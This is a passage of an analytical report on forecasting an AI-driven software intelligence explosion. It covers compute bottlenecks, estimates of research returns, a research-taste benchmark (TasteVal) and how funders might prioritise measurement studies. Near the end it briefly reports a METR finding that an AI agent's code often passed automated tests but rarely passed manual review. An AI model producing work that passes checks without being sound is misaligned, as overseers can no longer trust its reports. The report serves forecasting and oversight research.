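Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, put γ at about 0.67. In competitive markets, compute's share of research spending should equal its output elasticity, and they guess that this share is between 0.59 and 0.75. Suppose γ is two-thirds and σ is 0.5, which makes both exponents inside the brackets −1. With 100 times the labour and the same compute, research effort is:

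1 / (2/3 + 1/3 × 1/100) = 1.49

The table repeats the calculation for other values of σ.

| σ | Effort with 100 times the labour | Effort with 10,000 times the labour | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.49 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 0.83 | 3.1 | 5.2 | 7.6 |
| 1 | 4.6 | 22 | none |
| 2.58 | 20 | 1,700 | none |

The ceiling also depends on γ. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* gives an example with σ at about 0.83 in which unlimited AI labour makes software progress about 30 times as fast. This figure matches the formula with equal weights on labour and compute, but a weight of two-thirds on compute lowers the ceiling to 7.6. Even a capped speed-up can be large enough to matter, since at 30 times today's pace a company would make as much software progress in 12 days as it now makes in a year.

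Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, derive when fully automated research would keep speeding up without more compute. If σ is above 1, the returns to research effort only have to exceed the difficulty exponent β. If σ is exactly 1, labour's share of those returns alone has to exceed β. On Ho and Whitfill's figures, counting only that share cuts estimates of r to a third. If σ is below 1, the acceleration eventually ends unless discoveries get easier over time. If they did get easier, a fixed number of human researchers could have produced runaway growth without AI, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

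This derivation holds experiment compute fixed, but better software might also let each experiment use less compute. If each doubling of software efficiency let the same chips run twice as many AI researchers and twice as many useful experiments, σ would no longer matter, because both inputs would grow in proportion. Chan and colleagues list other ways around the bottleneck, including better extrapolation from small experiments and research that needs no experiments at all. Whether experiments come to need less compute depends on how large they have to be, and so do the only direct estimates of σ for AI companies.

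### One dataset, two answers

Whitfill and Wu inferred σ from how companies changed their mix of compute and staff as prices changed. For a company that minimises its costs:

ln(K/L) = σ × ln(wage / price of compute) + constant

If the price of compute halves relative to wages, a company with a σ of 1 will double its compute per researcher. A company with a σ of 2.58 will multiply it by about six, and one with a σ of 0 won't change it.

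The dataset has 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Headcounts came from a business database, and wages from financial statements and job postings. Nobody had published a series for research compute, so Whitfill and Wu estimated it by dividing each company's training compute by three, the ratio of training to research compute that one news outlet had reported for OpenAI in 2024.

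The baseline version gives a σ of 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34 or 0.66 depending on the method. On this estimate, labour can readily replace compute. The second version assumes that researchers need experiments close in size to the company's largest models. Instead of research compute, it therefore uses the number of such experiments the company could run, which is research compute divided by training compute. This gives a σ of −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18 or 0.42. In theory σ cannot be negative, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra labour is useless without more experiments.

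The same records can support both answers, depending on how compute is measured. As a simplified example, suppose the price of compute halves relative to wages, and a company with a constant number of researchers responds by using six times as much research compute. Its training runs also become six times as large. If we measure raw compute, the company bought far more of the input that became cheaper, so σ is 2.58. If we measure frontier-scale experiments, the company can run as many as before, although each one now costs three times as much relative to a researcher. It did not replace any of these experiments with labour, so σ is 0.

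Whitfill and Wu point out that if the baseline were correct, adding training compute to the calculation should not change σ, but it lowers σ from 2.58 to about zero. This is weaker evidence against the baseline than it seems because they assumed that research compute was always a third of training compute. The number of frontier-scale experiments a company can run then never changes, so experiments per employee vary only with headcount. They acknowledge that this could make the near-zero estimate badly wrong. That estimate fits the data more closely, but mostly because training compute is on both sides of the equation.

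The baseline estimate is also sensitive to how compute prices are calculated. When Whitfill and Wu used a different method, σ fell to 0.89, with a standard error of about 0.1. They describe the result as qualitatively similar, but the baseline σ is above 1 and this one is below it. With a γ of two-thirds, a σ of 0.89 would imply a ceiling of about 30.

History gives some reason to doubt a very low σ for raw compute. If σ were 0.5 and each researcher once had a thousandth of today's compute, doubling the staff at that time would have raised research effort by only about 0.025%, so companies would have had little reason to employ researchers. A low σ is easier to believe if the experiments researchers need have grown along with the models.

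### What more data would be worth

The two estimates of σ differ by 2.7, about four times the larger standard error. Most of this gap comes from the choice of what to count as an experiment, so four times as many observations would roughly halve the standard errors but probably leave most of the gap. If a government gave the two versions equal weight and would cap computing power only if the second were true, more precise estimates of σ within each version would do little to help it decide which to believe.

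A record of how much compute each company used for research each year would be much more useful. The number of frontier-scale experiments within each company's compute budget could then vary in the data, which would allow a proper test of the second version. The companies presumably have these records already, so the main obstacle is confidentiality.

Other evidence concerns how large experiments need to be. Josephson's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* finds that the algorithmic improvements that help most at large scale generally take the most compute to find and validate. This favours the second version. Epoch AI calls the argument for a compute bottleneck suggestive but the evidence for it shaky, and thinks automated researchers could plausibly overcome the bottleneck.

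Tadepalli calculates that learning σ would remove only 2% of the variance in whether a self-sustaining acceleration happens. But this σ is for substitution between research tasks, so a funder can't use the 2% figure to decide whether to pay for a study of substitution between labour and experiments.

### How much labour is behind a speed-up?

The output elasticity of labour, α, determines how much extra labour would be needed to explain a speed-up that has already happened. If software growth rises by a factor of g while compute stays on its usual path, the labour uplift needed is g^(1/α). The following table shows the uplift needed to triple software growth.

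| Source of the exponent | Labour exponent α | Uplift needed for a threefold rise |
|---|---|---|
| Greenblatt, cited by Kwa | 0.55 | 7.4 |
| Cotra | 0.5 | 9 |
| Kwa's model for METR, top of the range | 0.35 | 23 |
| Ho and Whitfill | 0.33 | 27 |
| Kwa's model for METR, bottom of the range | 0.1 | 59,000 |

Part of the disagreement may be about what counts as labour. Greenblatt's exponent applies to researchers who work faster, whereas Kwa's model treats automation as adding researchers to each remaining task. Extra people duplicate one another's work, so they should have a smaller exponent. If N times as many researchers are worth as much as the same researchers working N^0.7 times as fast, then 23 times as many are worth as much as the same researchers working nine times as fast. Someone who compares the 23 with a survey of how much faster staff are working would wrongly conclude that the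 survey figure is too low.

A second source of confusion is whether the speed-up refers to software or to overall progress. Kwa uses Greenblatt's exponents to calculate that research goes twice as fast at an uplift of about 3.5. Redwood Research estimates that an uplift of 4 would make AI progress only 1.75 times as fast. The two figures are nearly consistent, because with an exponent of 0.55, an uplift of 4 makes software growth 2.1 times as fast. If software normally supplies two-thirds of the growth in effective compute, overall progress is then 1.76 times as fast. Doubling the speed of overall progress would take an uplift of about 5.3.

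An analyst can also work backwards to the labour exponent. If a company measures both its uplift U and the factor g by which AI increases software growth, the exponent is ln(g) / ln(U). A threefold increase in growth gives an exponent of 0.48 if the uplift is 10, and 0.79 if it is 4. A twofold increase with an uplift of 12 gives only 0.28. These estimates are somewhat too low if part of the uplift only offsets harder discoveries. Better measurements of uplift and acceleration would therefore also narrow the estimate of the labour exponent, without a separate study.

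They could also rule out some values of σ. If labour alone tripled software growth, the ceiling must be at least 3, so σ must be at least 0.73 when γ is two-thirds. Even a 1.5-fold increase would require a σ of at least 0.5. The acceleration at Anthropic is evidence against a σ near zero if AI caused it by adding labour, not by reducing the compute that experiments need. It can't distinguish a σ of 0.8 from one of 2.58, because labour hasn't outgrown compute by enough.

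### When computing power grows more slowly

Labour's share hardly changes the date of automation in Kwa's model for METR, because automation increases labour while companies keep buying more chips. But compute per worker, counting both human and AI coders, is much lower than today in runs that reach 99% automation around 2030, and roughly the same as today in runs that take until about 2035. The value of σ therefore matters most in the early, fast takeoffs that a government would most want to prepare for. It would matter even more after automation, because software can multiply AI workers much faster than factories can produce chips.

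Growth in compute could supply much of the speed-up even before then. Kwa considers a case in which compute grows eightfold over two years while uplift reaches 3.5. With exponents of 0.45 for compute and 0.55 for labour, research would go 5.1 times as fast as it otherwise would. Compute accounts for a factor of about 2.5 and AI labour for 2.

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, examine what would happen if compute growth slowed. They assume that experiment compute, not labour, limits progress in algorithms. Under this assumption, more compute lengthens time horizons by allowing larger training runs and more of the experiments that lead to better algorithms. Both effects are proportional to the growth rate of compute, so halving that rate eventually halves the growth rate of time horizons.

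They applied this to OpenAI's projection of its compute spending, in which growth slows from about 2028. With that slowdown, an AI with a 50% chance of completing a one-month task arrives in 2033 instead of 2029. For an 80% chance, the delay is seven years, because the 80% horizon has further to grow and more of that growth falls in the slow period.

To test part of the model, Whitfill and colleagues compared models of different sizes within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, where the algorithms are largely the same. Horizons rose fairly steadily with training compute. A tenfold increase made the horizon about 2.8 times as long, with some levelling off among the largest models. They do not consider the result decisive, and the comparison tests only the effect of larger training runs, not whether labour could replace experiments in developing new algorithms.

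The assumption that labour doesn't matter also rules out a software-driven takeoff, so the forecast can't be evidence against one. In a version that includes human researchers, halving compute growth still cuts horizon growth by about 45%. This version gives labour a share of 0.67, although the estimate it cites from Ho and Whitfill gives that share to compute. Swapping the labour and compute shares would bring the cut slightly closer to 50%.

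Recent evidence fits this model poorly. According to METR, faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration at Anthropic. Unless experiment compute grew much faster, labour must therefore have contributed more than the model allows.

The difference matters to a government that might cap computing power. If experiments are the bottleneck, a cap would slow AI research almost in proportion to the cut in computing power, even after AI can do all the work. If σ is 2.58, 100 times the labour would still make research 20 times as fast under the cap, so the government would also need a way to restrict the use of AI in research.

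### Changing researchers' compute budgets

Ho and Whitfill argue that statistical work on existing data has yielded most of what it can, and that experiments are now the best way to make progress. They suggest, for example, giving researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and measuring how much software innovation each group achieves. Whitfill and Wu also plan randomised trials to estimate σ.

A trial can't multiply the human workforce by 100, but it can give each researcher a hundredth of the usual compute. In the constant-elasticity function, this reproduces the compute shortage that would follow a hundredfold increase in labour, because the shortage depends on the ratio of labour to compute. The next table gives the expected research effort, again with a γ of two-thirds.

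| σ | 10% less compute | A tenth of the compute | A hundredth of the compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 93.1% | 14% | 1.5% |
| 0.83 | 93.2% | 19% | 3.1% |
| 1 | 93.2% | 22% | 4.6% |
| 2.58 | 93.3% | 32% | 20% |

We can learn almost nothing about σ from small cuts to researchers' compute, but with large cuts we can distinguish between its possible values using far fewer people. Suppose a researcher one standard deviation above the typical level produces 2.7 times as much as a typical researcher. A trial that cuts compute to a tenth would need about 25 researchers in each of two groups to distinguish a σ of 0.5 from 2.58, but almost 1,300 in each to distinguish 0.83 from 1. Cutting compute to a hundredth would reduce that 1,300 to about 90. These illustrative figures are for an 80% chance of detecting the difference, assuming the experimenters already know γ.

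The experimenters probably wouldn't know γ well enough to estimate σ from a single cut in compute. Cutting compute to a hundredth leaves 3.2% of the original effort if γ is 0.75 and σ is 1, and almost the same if γ is two-thirds and σ is 0.83. The trial would therefore need cuts of several sizes to estimate both elasticities together, and more participants than these figures suggest.

To find out which of Whitfill and Wu's versions is right, the trial could also vary the size of the model that researchers are trying to improve. If raw compute matters, a fixed compute budget should be about as useful for a large model as for a small one. If researchers need near-frontier experiments, the same budget should produce less as the model grows. As a complementary test, Ho and Whitfill suggest checking whether algorithms that work in small training runs also work in large ones. If most do, compute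 may be less of a bottleneck. But a test at the frontier requires a frontier training run, and few organisations have enough compute for one.

Companies could get some evidence more easily from accidental compute shortages in their own history. If a shipment of chips arrived late and one team had to wait three months for its share, the company could compare that team's progress with that of teams whose chips arrived on time. Ordinary budget decisions are less informative because managers give more compute to projects they already expect to succeed, which makes compute look more productive than it is. However, researchers facing a temporary shortage may just postpone their large experiments. Over a longer period they might learn to manage without them, so a three-month study could underestimate σ, the elasticity of substitution between research labour and compute.

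Once AI agents can do enough of the research, they could replace people in studies of how labour and compute affect research progress. A company could then run hundreds of copies with different compute budgets, and could increase labour by giving some projects 100 times as many agents. The results would apply most clearly to small research problems, where experiments need little compute. The company would still have to check whether the agents' discoveries worked in its largest models.

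## Do research returns diminish faster than AI improves?

Even with enough computing power for experiments, automated research would accelerate only if AI improved faster than discoveries became harder to make. Published estimates fall on both sides of that threshold. Most are estimates of r, the returns to research, which must exceed 1 for fully automated research to accelerate.

### Estimates from past progress

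When research input and software efficiency both grow steadily, r is the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of input. Tadepalli estimates that AI efficiency has doubled about every 9.0 months and the number of staff at leading AI companies about every 9.7 months, which gives an r of about 1.07.

Other researchers have made the same comparison for particular fields. Ho and Whitfill studied three fields of AI research for Epoch AI, and an earlier study by Ege Erdil and colleagues (2024) used computer chess. Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden (2025) used computer vision for a Forethought model of how fast and how far a software-driven takeoff would go. Daniel Eth and Davidson (2025) gave only a range. The table uses the figures Tadepalli collected.

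| Estimate | Field | Central r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and Whitfill | language models | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 |
| Ho and Whitfill | computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 |
| Davidson and Houlden | computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4 to 3.6 |
| Tadepalli | mostly the cost of running language models | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 |
| Erdil and colleagues | computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53 to 1.12 |
| Eth and Davidson | several | none | 1 to 4 |

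Taken at face value, the statistical ranges imply that the chance that r is above 1 is about 97% for language models, 76% for computer vision in Ho and Whitfill's data, and 13% for chess. Language models are the most relevant field, so the evidence leans towards acceleration. But these ranges leave out several errors that could matter more than the statistical ones.

### What could bias the estimates

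Companies bought far more computing power while researchers were improving the software, so the two effects are hard to separate. Chan and colleagues warn that this would make r look too high. Suppose that half the measured gain in language-model efficiency, on a logarithmic scale, appeared only because models became larger. That half would disappear if computing power were fixed, and Ho and Whitfill's estimate of r would fall from 1.89 to 0.95. If we instead counted only labour's share of the credit for discoveries, about a third, the original 1.89 would fall to 0.63.

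Research labour is also hard to count. Ho and Whitfill counted the people who had published papers in each field. This misses researchers in neighbouring fields whose ideas helped, which distorts the estimate of r if those fields grew at a different rate. The next table keeps Tadepalli's estimate of efficiency growth, 2.5-fold a year, and changes only the measure of research input.

| Measure of research input | Growth per year | r |
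|---|---|---|
| Research and engineering staff across the AI sector | 1.2-fold | 4.4 |
| Staff at leading AI companies | 2.4-fold | 1.07 |
| Staff and experiment compute combined | 3.2-fold | 0.80 |

The best row depends on where the useful ideas come from. If companies mostly build on one another's research, the count should cover the whole sector. If most progress happens in secret inside a few companies, those companies' staff numbers are more relevant.

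The equations may also fail at the speeds of an AI takeoff. According to Chan and colleagues, economists have checked them against growth of a few per cent a year. AI software has improved much faster than that, but the number of people working on it has only roughly doubled each year. Chan and colleagues estimate that one leading company could run the equivalent of at least two million researchers if expert-level AI cost no more to run than today's systems. Leading companies now employ thousands. Some problems have to be solved in sequence, so a sudden thousandfold increase in labour might achieve much less than the equations predict.

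Some errors could instead make estimates of r too low. Most estimates cover only the initial training of a model and leave out later training and better tools. They may also undervalue gains in the quality of AI researchers. Whatever r is today, it must eventually drop below 1 as AI approaches physical limits.

Company records would help more than further studies of published papers. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments require companies to report how they divide research spending between people, experiments and running AI researchers. From 2026 onwards, analysts also need to add AI's work to the staff count. Tadepalli could ignore it because AI did little of the research in the earlier data, but ignoring it now would lead analysts to underestimate the growth in research input and overestimate r.

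### A ratio with two unknown parts

The ratio r is the labour exponent α divided by the difficulty exponent β. It can be estimated from steady historical growth, but α and β can't be estimated separately that way. Across Ho and Whitfill's three fields, α averages 1.40 and β averages 1.01. An α of 1.40 would mean that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast, which is implausible if researchers duplicate one another's work.

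A smaller α with the same r implies a smaller β and a much slower takeoff. In the table, the first doubling of software efficiency takes 4.5 months, as Chan and colleagues assume.

| α | β if r stays at 1.39 | Time until progress is ten times as fast |
|---|---|---|
| 1.40 | 1.01 | 17 months |
| 0.50 | 0.36 | 44 months |
| 0.33 | 0.24 | 66 months |

A government that knew r exactly would therefore still need a separate estimate of α to know whether it had one year or five to respond.

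### Cheaper AI and more capable AI

Unlike a single r, Tadepalli's two conditions distinguish AI efficiency from AI capability. Efficiency is how much research a unit of computing power produces on tasks that AI can already do, and capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do.

The next table shows total research output as a multiple of what the human staff would produce alone. The figures come from Tadepalli's formula, using its central value for how easily one research task can replace another.

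| Share of tasks AI can do | AI labour 10 times the human staff | AI labour 1,000 times the human staff | Unlimited AI labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4.3 | 5.8 | 5.9 |
| 90% | 11 | 210 | 370 |
| 99% | 11 | 960 | 130,000 |

If AI can do only half the tasks, a hundredfold increase in AI labour raises output by about a third, because people still have to do the other half. If AI labour stays at ten times the human staff, automating 99% of tasks instead of 90% doesn't raise output, because the same AI labour is spread over more tasks.

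Researchers need to measure how quickly AI is becoming cheaper to run, as opposed to cheaper to train, and how quickly the share of tasks that only people can do is shrinking. Tadepalli's central figure for capability is 3.45, well above the threshold of 1, and the figure for efficiency is lower than the one for capability in 80% of simulations.

The capability figure is uncertain because it depends on sparse data about long tasks. Tadepalli infers it from METR's time horizons and from how long research tasks take people. If long tasks become rarer at the rate seen in METR's data, each doubling of the time horizon lets AI take over about 60% of the remaining work. That rate comes from only 15 tasks longer than four hours. The longest took people 18.5 hours, whereas research projects can last months. When Tadepalli includes tasks longer than one hour, each doubling covers only about 30% of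 the remaining work, which would lower the capability figure to 1.4.

Direct records of automation would avoid this extrapolation. Anthropic has sorted its model research into 378 categories and rated how far AI has automated each one, but Tadepalli notes that the company published only the totals. Chan and colleagues report that the share of Anthropic's research done by AI with only high-level supervision rose from 1% to 26% between March and August 2026. The share not done this way therefore fell from 99% to 74%. If software caused 46% of this change, which is the share Tadepalli uses for time horizons, the capability figure would be about 0.96.

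That rough estimate is probably too low, because companies take time to hand over work that AI can already do, and automation tends to start slowly. Still, it also puts capability near the threshold. Publishing the ratings for each category would show whether the remaining work is made up of tasks that AI will soon be able to do or a few that are hard to automate.

### When better taste is enough

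Tadepalli's model leaves out a takeoff driven by AI with better research taste than any human. If AI surpasses the best people at choosing research directions, this only makes that task more efficient in the model. In the AI Futures Project's model, taste multiplies how much a company learns from its experiments.

The model's original settings put the best researcher in a thousand, about three standard deviations above the median, at 3.7 times the median researcher's taste. In the model, AI gains a fixed number of standard deviations each time effective compute grows by a given factor. The model extends the same scale beyond the human range, where no human data can test it, so an AI another three standard deviations above that researcher would have nearly 14 times the median taste.

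Taste alone can sustain an acceleration if m, the number of times taste doubles for each doubling of effective compute, exceeds β. For example, if m is 0.5 and β is 0.4, doubling software efficiency improves taste by 41% but makes further progress 32% harder. If β is 0.6 instead, progress becomes 52% harder and the acceleration fades. In simulations, m exceeded β in 51% of runs with Kokotajlo's August 2026 inputs and in 38% with Lifland's December 2025 inputs.

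We can't answer this from the historical estimates of r, because the answer depends on whether m exceeds β. The earlier table shows that β could be 0.24 or 1.01 with the same r.

### Measuring taste with TasteVal

The AI Futures Project's forecast of takeoff speed depends most on how quickly research taste improves. Forecasters had to set that rate by judgement until October, when Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) published a direct test in *TasteVal*.

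In TasteVal, the AI model under test decides which experiments to run and what to conclude from them. A separate agent, always Claude Opus 4.8, writes the code, so the tested model's programming skill should matter little. Each attempt gets 40 hours of computing on one Nvidia H100 chip. The tested model gets a score for each solution it submits, but the final result comes from a hidden test.

The eight tasks are secret to prevent AI companies from training on them, but Jaffe and Sherburn published an example they did not use. In this example, the researcher has about five billion tokens, or small pieces of text, from unfiltered web pages in nine languages. The researcher must choose 500 million of them to train a small language model to predict high-quality text as well as possible.

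Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts, some of whom had recently worked at OpenAI or Google DeepMind. At least two experts attempted each task with the same coding agent and computing budget as the AI models, but they could not use AI to design experiments or interpret results. The best human attempt at each task became the baseline. If the best expert needed 40 hours to reach a score and a model needed 20, the model's compute multiplier is 2.

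| | Compute multiplier | Final score relative to the best expert |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.03 | 0.22 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.28 | 0.70 |
| Claude Opus 5.0 | 1.29 | 1.11 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.30 | 1.14 |

The 95% confidence interval for Opus 5.5's multiplier is 1.15 to 4.37, so it probably has better taste than the experts on these tasks. An average attempt by Opus 5.5 cost $282, compared with $9,123 for an expert. The multiplier of the leading models doubled every 14 months until December 2025, and every 3.0 months after that (interval 1.7 to 5.0 months).

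Final scores show no such acceleration, doubling every 14.6 months throughout. Final scores and the compute multiplier can differ because progress on a task slows towards the end. If an expert spends the last 20 hours raising a score from 0.95 to 1, a model that is only slightly better might reach 1 in half the time. Takeoff models depend on how quickly research advances, so the compute multiplier is the more relevant measure. But small differences in score can change the multiplier a lot, and the fast trend covers less than a year.

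Models may also improve their research taste by thinking longer. When Jaffe and Sherburn made Opus 5.0 keep thinking between experiments, it became an estimated 1.38 times as efficient and cost 53% more. The interval runs from 0.86 to 2.18, so the extra thinking may not have helped. If the effect is real, a company short of compute for experiments could partly compensate by spending more on running its AI researchers.

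### How the measurement changed the forecasts

In August, Lifland's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* had already cited a forthcoming evaluation from P-Zero Research that found Opus 5 about level with human experts. This was almost certainly TasteVal, because Jaffe and Sherburn work at P-Zero Research and their result for Opus 5.0 is close to 1.

Lifland raised the rate at which AI gains standard deviations of taste from 2.1 to 2.3, and raised the advantage of a top researcher over a median one from 3.7 to 4. Together, these changes raise m by about 16%. Kokotajlo made no change because his rate was already 3. Brendan Halstead, choosing inputs for the first time, picked 2.69, partly because of the same results. The evaluation therefore brought the forecasters' estimates somewhat closer together.

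The published trend is much faster than any of these values imply. In TasteVal, the multiplier has recently doubled for every 4.6 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, compared with about 8 points under Kokotajlo's inputs. If their other settings are similar, Lifland's value moved from about 12 points to about 10. When Jaffe and Sherburn put 4.6 into the model with Kokotajlo's other inputs, the share of simulations with a taste-driven acceleration rose from 51% to 88%, and the median date for superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028.

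A rough conversion shows how much this depends on which trend continues. The August update put growth in the index at 15 points a year. If effective compute grows 13-fold a year, each doubling corresponds to about 4 points.

| Points on the index per doubling of taste | m | Enough if β is 0.24? | If β is 0.36? | If β is 1.01? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15.7 (TasteVal, before December 2025) | 0.26 | barely | no | no |
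| 8 (Kokotajlo's inputs) | 0.51 | yes | yes | no |
| 4.6 (TasteVal, since December 2025) | 0.88 | yes | yes | no |

The confidence interval for the recent rate is 3.1 to 8.8 points, which includes Kokotajlo's value. TasteVal is therefore good evidence that taste isn't improving very slowly, but it can't show that Kokotajlo's inputs were too cautious. Knowing β more precisely could matter just as much.

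Jaffe and Sherburn also applied their result to the model by Cunningham and colleagues. In that model, progress sustains itself only if each extra point on the index increases research effort by about 15%, and reported uplift suggested only about 9%. Counting improvements in taste would close the gap for most plausible inputs, but only if AI directs all experiments and companies spend nothing on human researchers. If people still received a third of research spending, progress could not sustain itself once experiments took more than about 30% of that spending. Ho and Whitfill estimate that compute already takes about two-thirds of research spending. Unless most of that compute runs AI researchers, keeping people in the remaining jobs could prevent progress from sustaining itself.

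### Do checkable tasks stand in for open-ended research?

TasteVal tests whether a model can make progress on a problem that someone else has chosen and that can be scored quickly and reliably. Researchers at AI companies often must decide which problem is worth solving and how to tell whether they have solved it. They also work with much larger models, on which one experiment can use far more compute than 40 hours on a single chip.

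Jaffe and Sherburn tested how much a clear score matters by hiding it in four of the tasks. Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and Opus 4.5's fell from 0.14 to 0.057. With only four tasks, neither drop is statistically significant. The experts never tried the harder versions, so their performance might have dropped too.

Both models lost a similar proportion, so there is no sign that taste improves more slowly when the goal is vague. Whether it does matters more to a takeoff model than the size of the drop. If vague goals always halve the multiplier, and the multiplier doubles every three months, AI reaches any given level of taste only three months later. If vague goals also slow the growth, the delay keeps getting longer. Results from two models are weak evidence about which case holds.

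Jaffe and Sherburn had another AI model classify 540 of the AI solutions. Most either tuned a known method or combined several. None contained a newly invented component, but neither did any of the human experts' solutions. The result is weak evidence about whether AI can invent new methods, because the tasks don't appear to require it. If progress later depends on such inventions, the recent trend could slow without TasteVal results indicating it in advance.

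The models also had habits that might matter more in real research. The strongest experts first measured how much results varied by chance, then ignored any improvement smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check whether an improvement was real. This does little harm on a small task with a reliable score, but a company that mistakes a chance result for progress could waste a training run lasting months.

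Models' ability to predict experimental results, a related skill, has improved more steadily. Jaffe and Sherburn asked models to use earlier attempts to predict the scores of 1,173 experiments. The best models have closed about half the gap between a simple guess and the most accurate prediction possible. At the current pace, they would close 90% of it around October 2030. A researcher who can predict a result doesn't need to run the experiment, so progress in prediction is a useful check on the faster trend in the compute multiplier.

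Similar doubts apply to other tests of automated research. Prime Intellect, an AI company, had 18 models try to speed up the training of nanoGPT, a small language model, in runs lasting up to eight days. The company considers this a useful test because feedback comes quickly, but it is not confident that the resulting methods would work at larger scales or that anyone would use them to train real models.

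The largest gap in TasteVal is that it does not measure how well AI chooses problems. Suppose overall taste depends equally on choosing problems and designing experiments, so m is the average of their rates of improvement. If experimental taste keeps improving at 0.88 but the choice of problems improves at the older rate of 0.26, m is 0.57. If the choice of problems does not improve at all, m is 0.44. Both values are close to the one implied by Kokotajlo's inputs, so slow progress in choosing problems could cancel most of the change that TasteVal would otherwise make to the forecast.

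Testing how well AI chooses problems is harder, because it may take months to learn whether a research direction was good. Jaffe and Sherburn note that other evaluations avoid the wait by asking models to judge finished papers or by comparing their opinions with experts' opinions. But measuring agreement with experts can't identify taste better than theirs, and a taste-driven takeoff requires AI with better taste. A company could instead record which projects its AI and its researchers each recommend, fund some from both lists, and compare the results a few months later.

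The cheapest next step would be to give human experts the versions of TasteVal with hidden scores. Testing 12 experts on the four tasks would cost about $110,000, assuming the same cost per attempt as in the original study. This would show whether people cope better than AI when the goal is unclear, though the experts would still be working on problems that someone else had chosen.

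## How should measuring effort be divided?

A quantity can be well worth knowing and still be a poor target for research if the available studies are too inaccurate or too slow to help. A funder dividing a budget therefore has to assess how useful each study would be, as well as how much each quantity is worth knowing.

The expected value of sample information, or EVSI, is the average gain from seeing the result of a particular study before choosing. The formula is the one for EVPPI, with the study's result, Y, in place of the exact value of a quantity:

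EVSI(Y) = minᵢ E[L(i, X)] − E[minᵢ E[L(i, X) | Y]]

Heath, Kunst and colleagues (2019), in *Calculating the Expected Value of Sample Information in Practice*, recommend giving priority to the study with the highest net value, which is its EVSI minus its expected cost. Analysts have rarely used EVSI, partly because the calculation was slow. On three health models, ordinary nested simulation took weeks, while four newer methods gave similar answers in minutes or hours.

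### When the less valuable quantity has the better test

In the earlier example, a government that can prepare for a fast takeoff at a cost of 30 would gain 8 from knowing A (the date of full automation) and 5 from knowing B (whether r is above 1). Suppose it can't learn A exactly but can commission a test that is right 80% of the time, whatever the true date.

1. The test points to automation in one year with a probability of 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.44.
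2. After that result, the chance that automation really is one year away is 0.32/0.44, or 73%. Waiting would cost 0.73 × 0.5 × 100 = 36 on average, so the government prepares at a cost of 30.
3. The test points to five years with a probability of 0.56. The chance of early automation is then 0.08/0.56, or 14%, and waiting costs about 7 on average, so the government waits.
4. The average cost is 0.44 × 30 + 0.56 × 7.1 = 17.2. Without the test it was 20, so the test is worth 2.8.

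The table repeats these steps for two other tests.

| Test | Chance of an alarming result | Average harm from waiting after it | Choice after it | Average cost | Value of the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, 80% accurate | 0.44 | 36 | prepare | 17.2 | 2.8 |
| B, 95% accurate | 0.50 | 38 | prepare | 16 | 4 |
| A, 60% accurate | 0.48 | 25 | wait | 20 | 0 |

The government should prefer the 95% accurate test of B to the 80% accurate test of A, even though A is more worth knowing. The 60% accurate test is worthless because the government would wait regardless of the result. A test of A has to be at least 69% accurate to be worth anything, and about 85% accurate to match the test of B.

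Subtracting the cost of each test can reverse the ranking again. If the 80% accurate test of A costs 0.5 and the test of B costs 2, the net values are 2.3 for A and 2 for B.

A funder can reject a study without any arithmetic if no plausible result would change the decision. Redwood Research did something similar when it named in advance an uplift that would change its forecasts.

### How much accuracy to buy

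A funder can often improve accuracy by running a larger study or repeating a small one. The next table shows the value of repeating a test of A if the errors are independent.

| Number of tests | Each right 80% of the time | Each right 60% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.8 | 0 |
| 2 | 4.4 | 0 |
| 3 | 5.3 | 0.6 |
| 5 | 6.5 | 1.1 |
| 10 | 7.6 | 2.1 |

Each repetition of the more accurate test adds less value than the one before, and at a price of 1 per test the government should buy two. One or two of the weaker tests are worth nothing, but three have some value. A funder who pays for one weak study on each of ten questions could therefore get nothing useful, when ten studies of one question would have helped.

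Running more tests doesn't help if they all have the same flaw. METR (2025) ran an AI agent on a few tasks from its trial with software developers and found that the code often passed all the automated tests but very rarely passed manual review. Running the same automated tests on thousands more tasks would have given a more precise but equally misleading figure.

The same applies to surveys if respondents share a tendency to exaggerate. A funder who already has a large survey would probably learn more from a small trial than from a larger survey.

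### Studies that pay only in combination

If preparing costs 45, learning A alone is worth 2, learning B alone is worth nothing, and learning both is worth 11. Suppose a study that settles A costs 5 and one that settles B costs 1. A funder who assessed each study separately would reject both, although together they are worth 5 more than they cost.

The government can do better still by running the two studies one after the other, because the first result may make the second study unnecessary. If it starts with A, it needs to study B only when automation is one year away. If it starts with B, it needs to study A only when r is above 1.

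| Plan | Expected cost of the studies | Net value |
|---|---|---|
| Study A only | 5 | −3 |
| Study B only | 1 | −1 |
| Study both at once | 6 | 5 |
| Study A, then B if needed | 5.4 | 5.6 |
| Study B, then A if needed | 3.5 | 7.5 |

The best plan is to study B first, even though measuring B alone is worth nothing, because half the time the cheap study of B means the government doesn't have to pay for an expensive study of A.

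Evaluators of AI companies could also start with the smaller study. Before Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) made a preliminary assessment of how well the model could do AI research. The assessment relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one employee. METR also ran a few of its own tests during ten working days of access to the model. An evaluator could do a light check like this for every new model, and begin a full assessment like the 11-week one at Anthropic only when the check suggests that the pace has changed.

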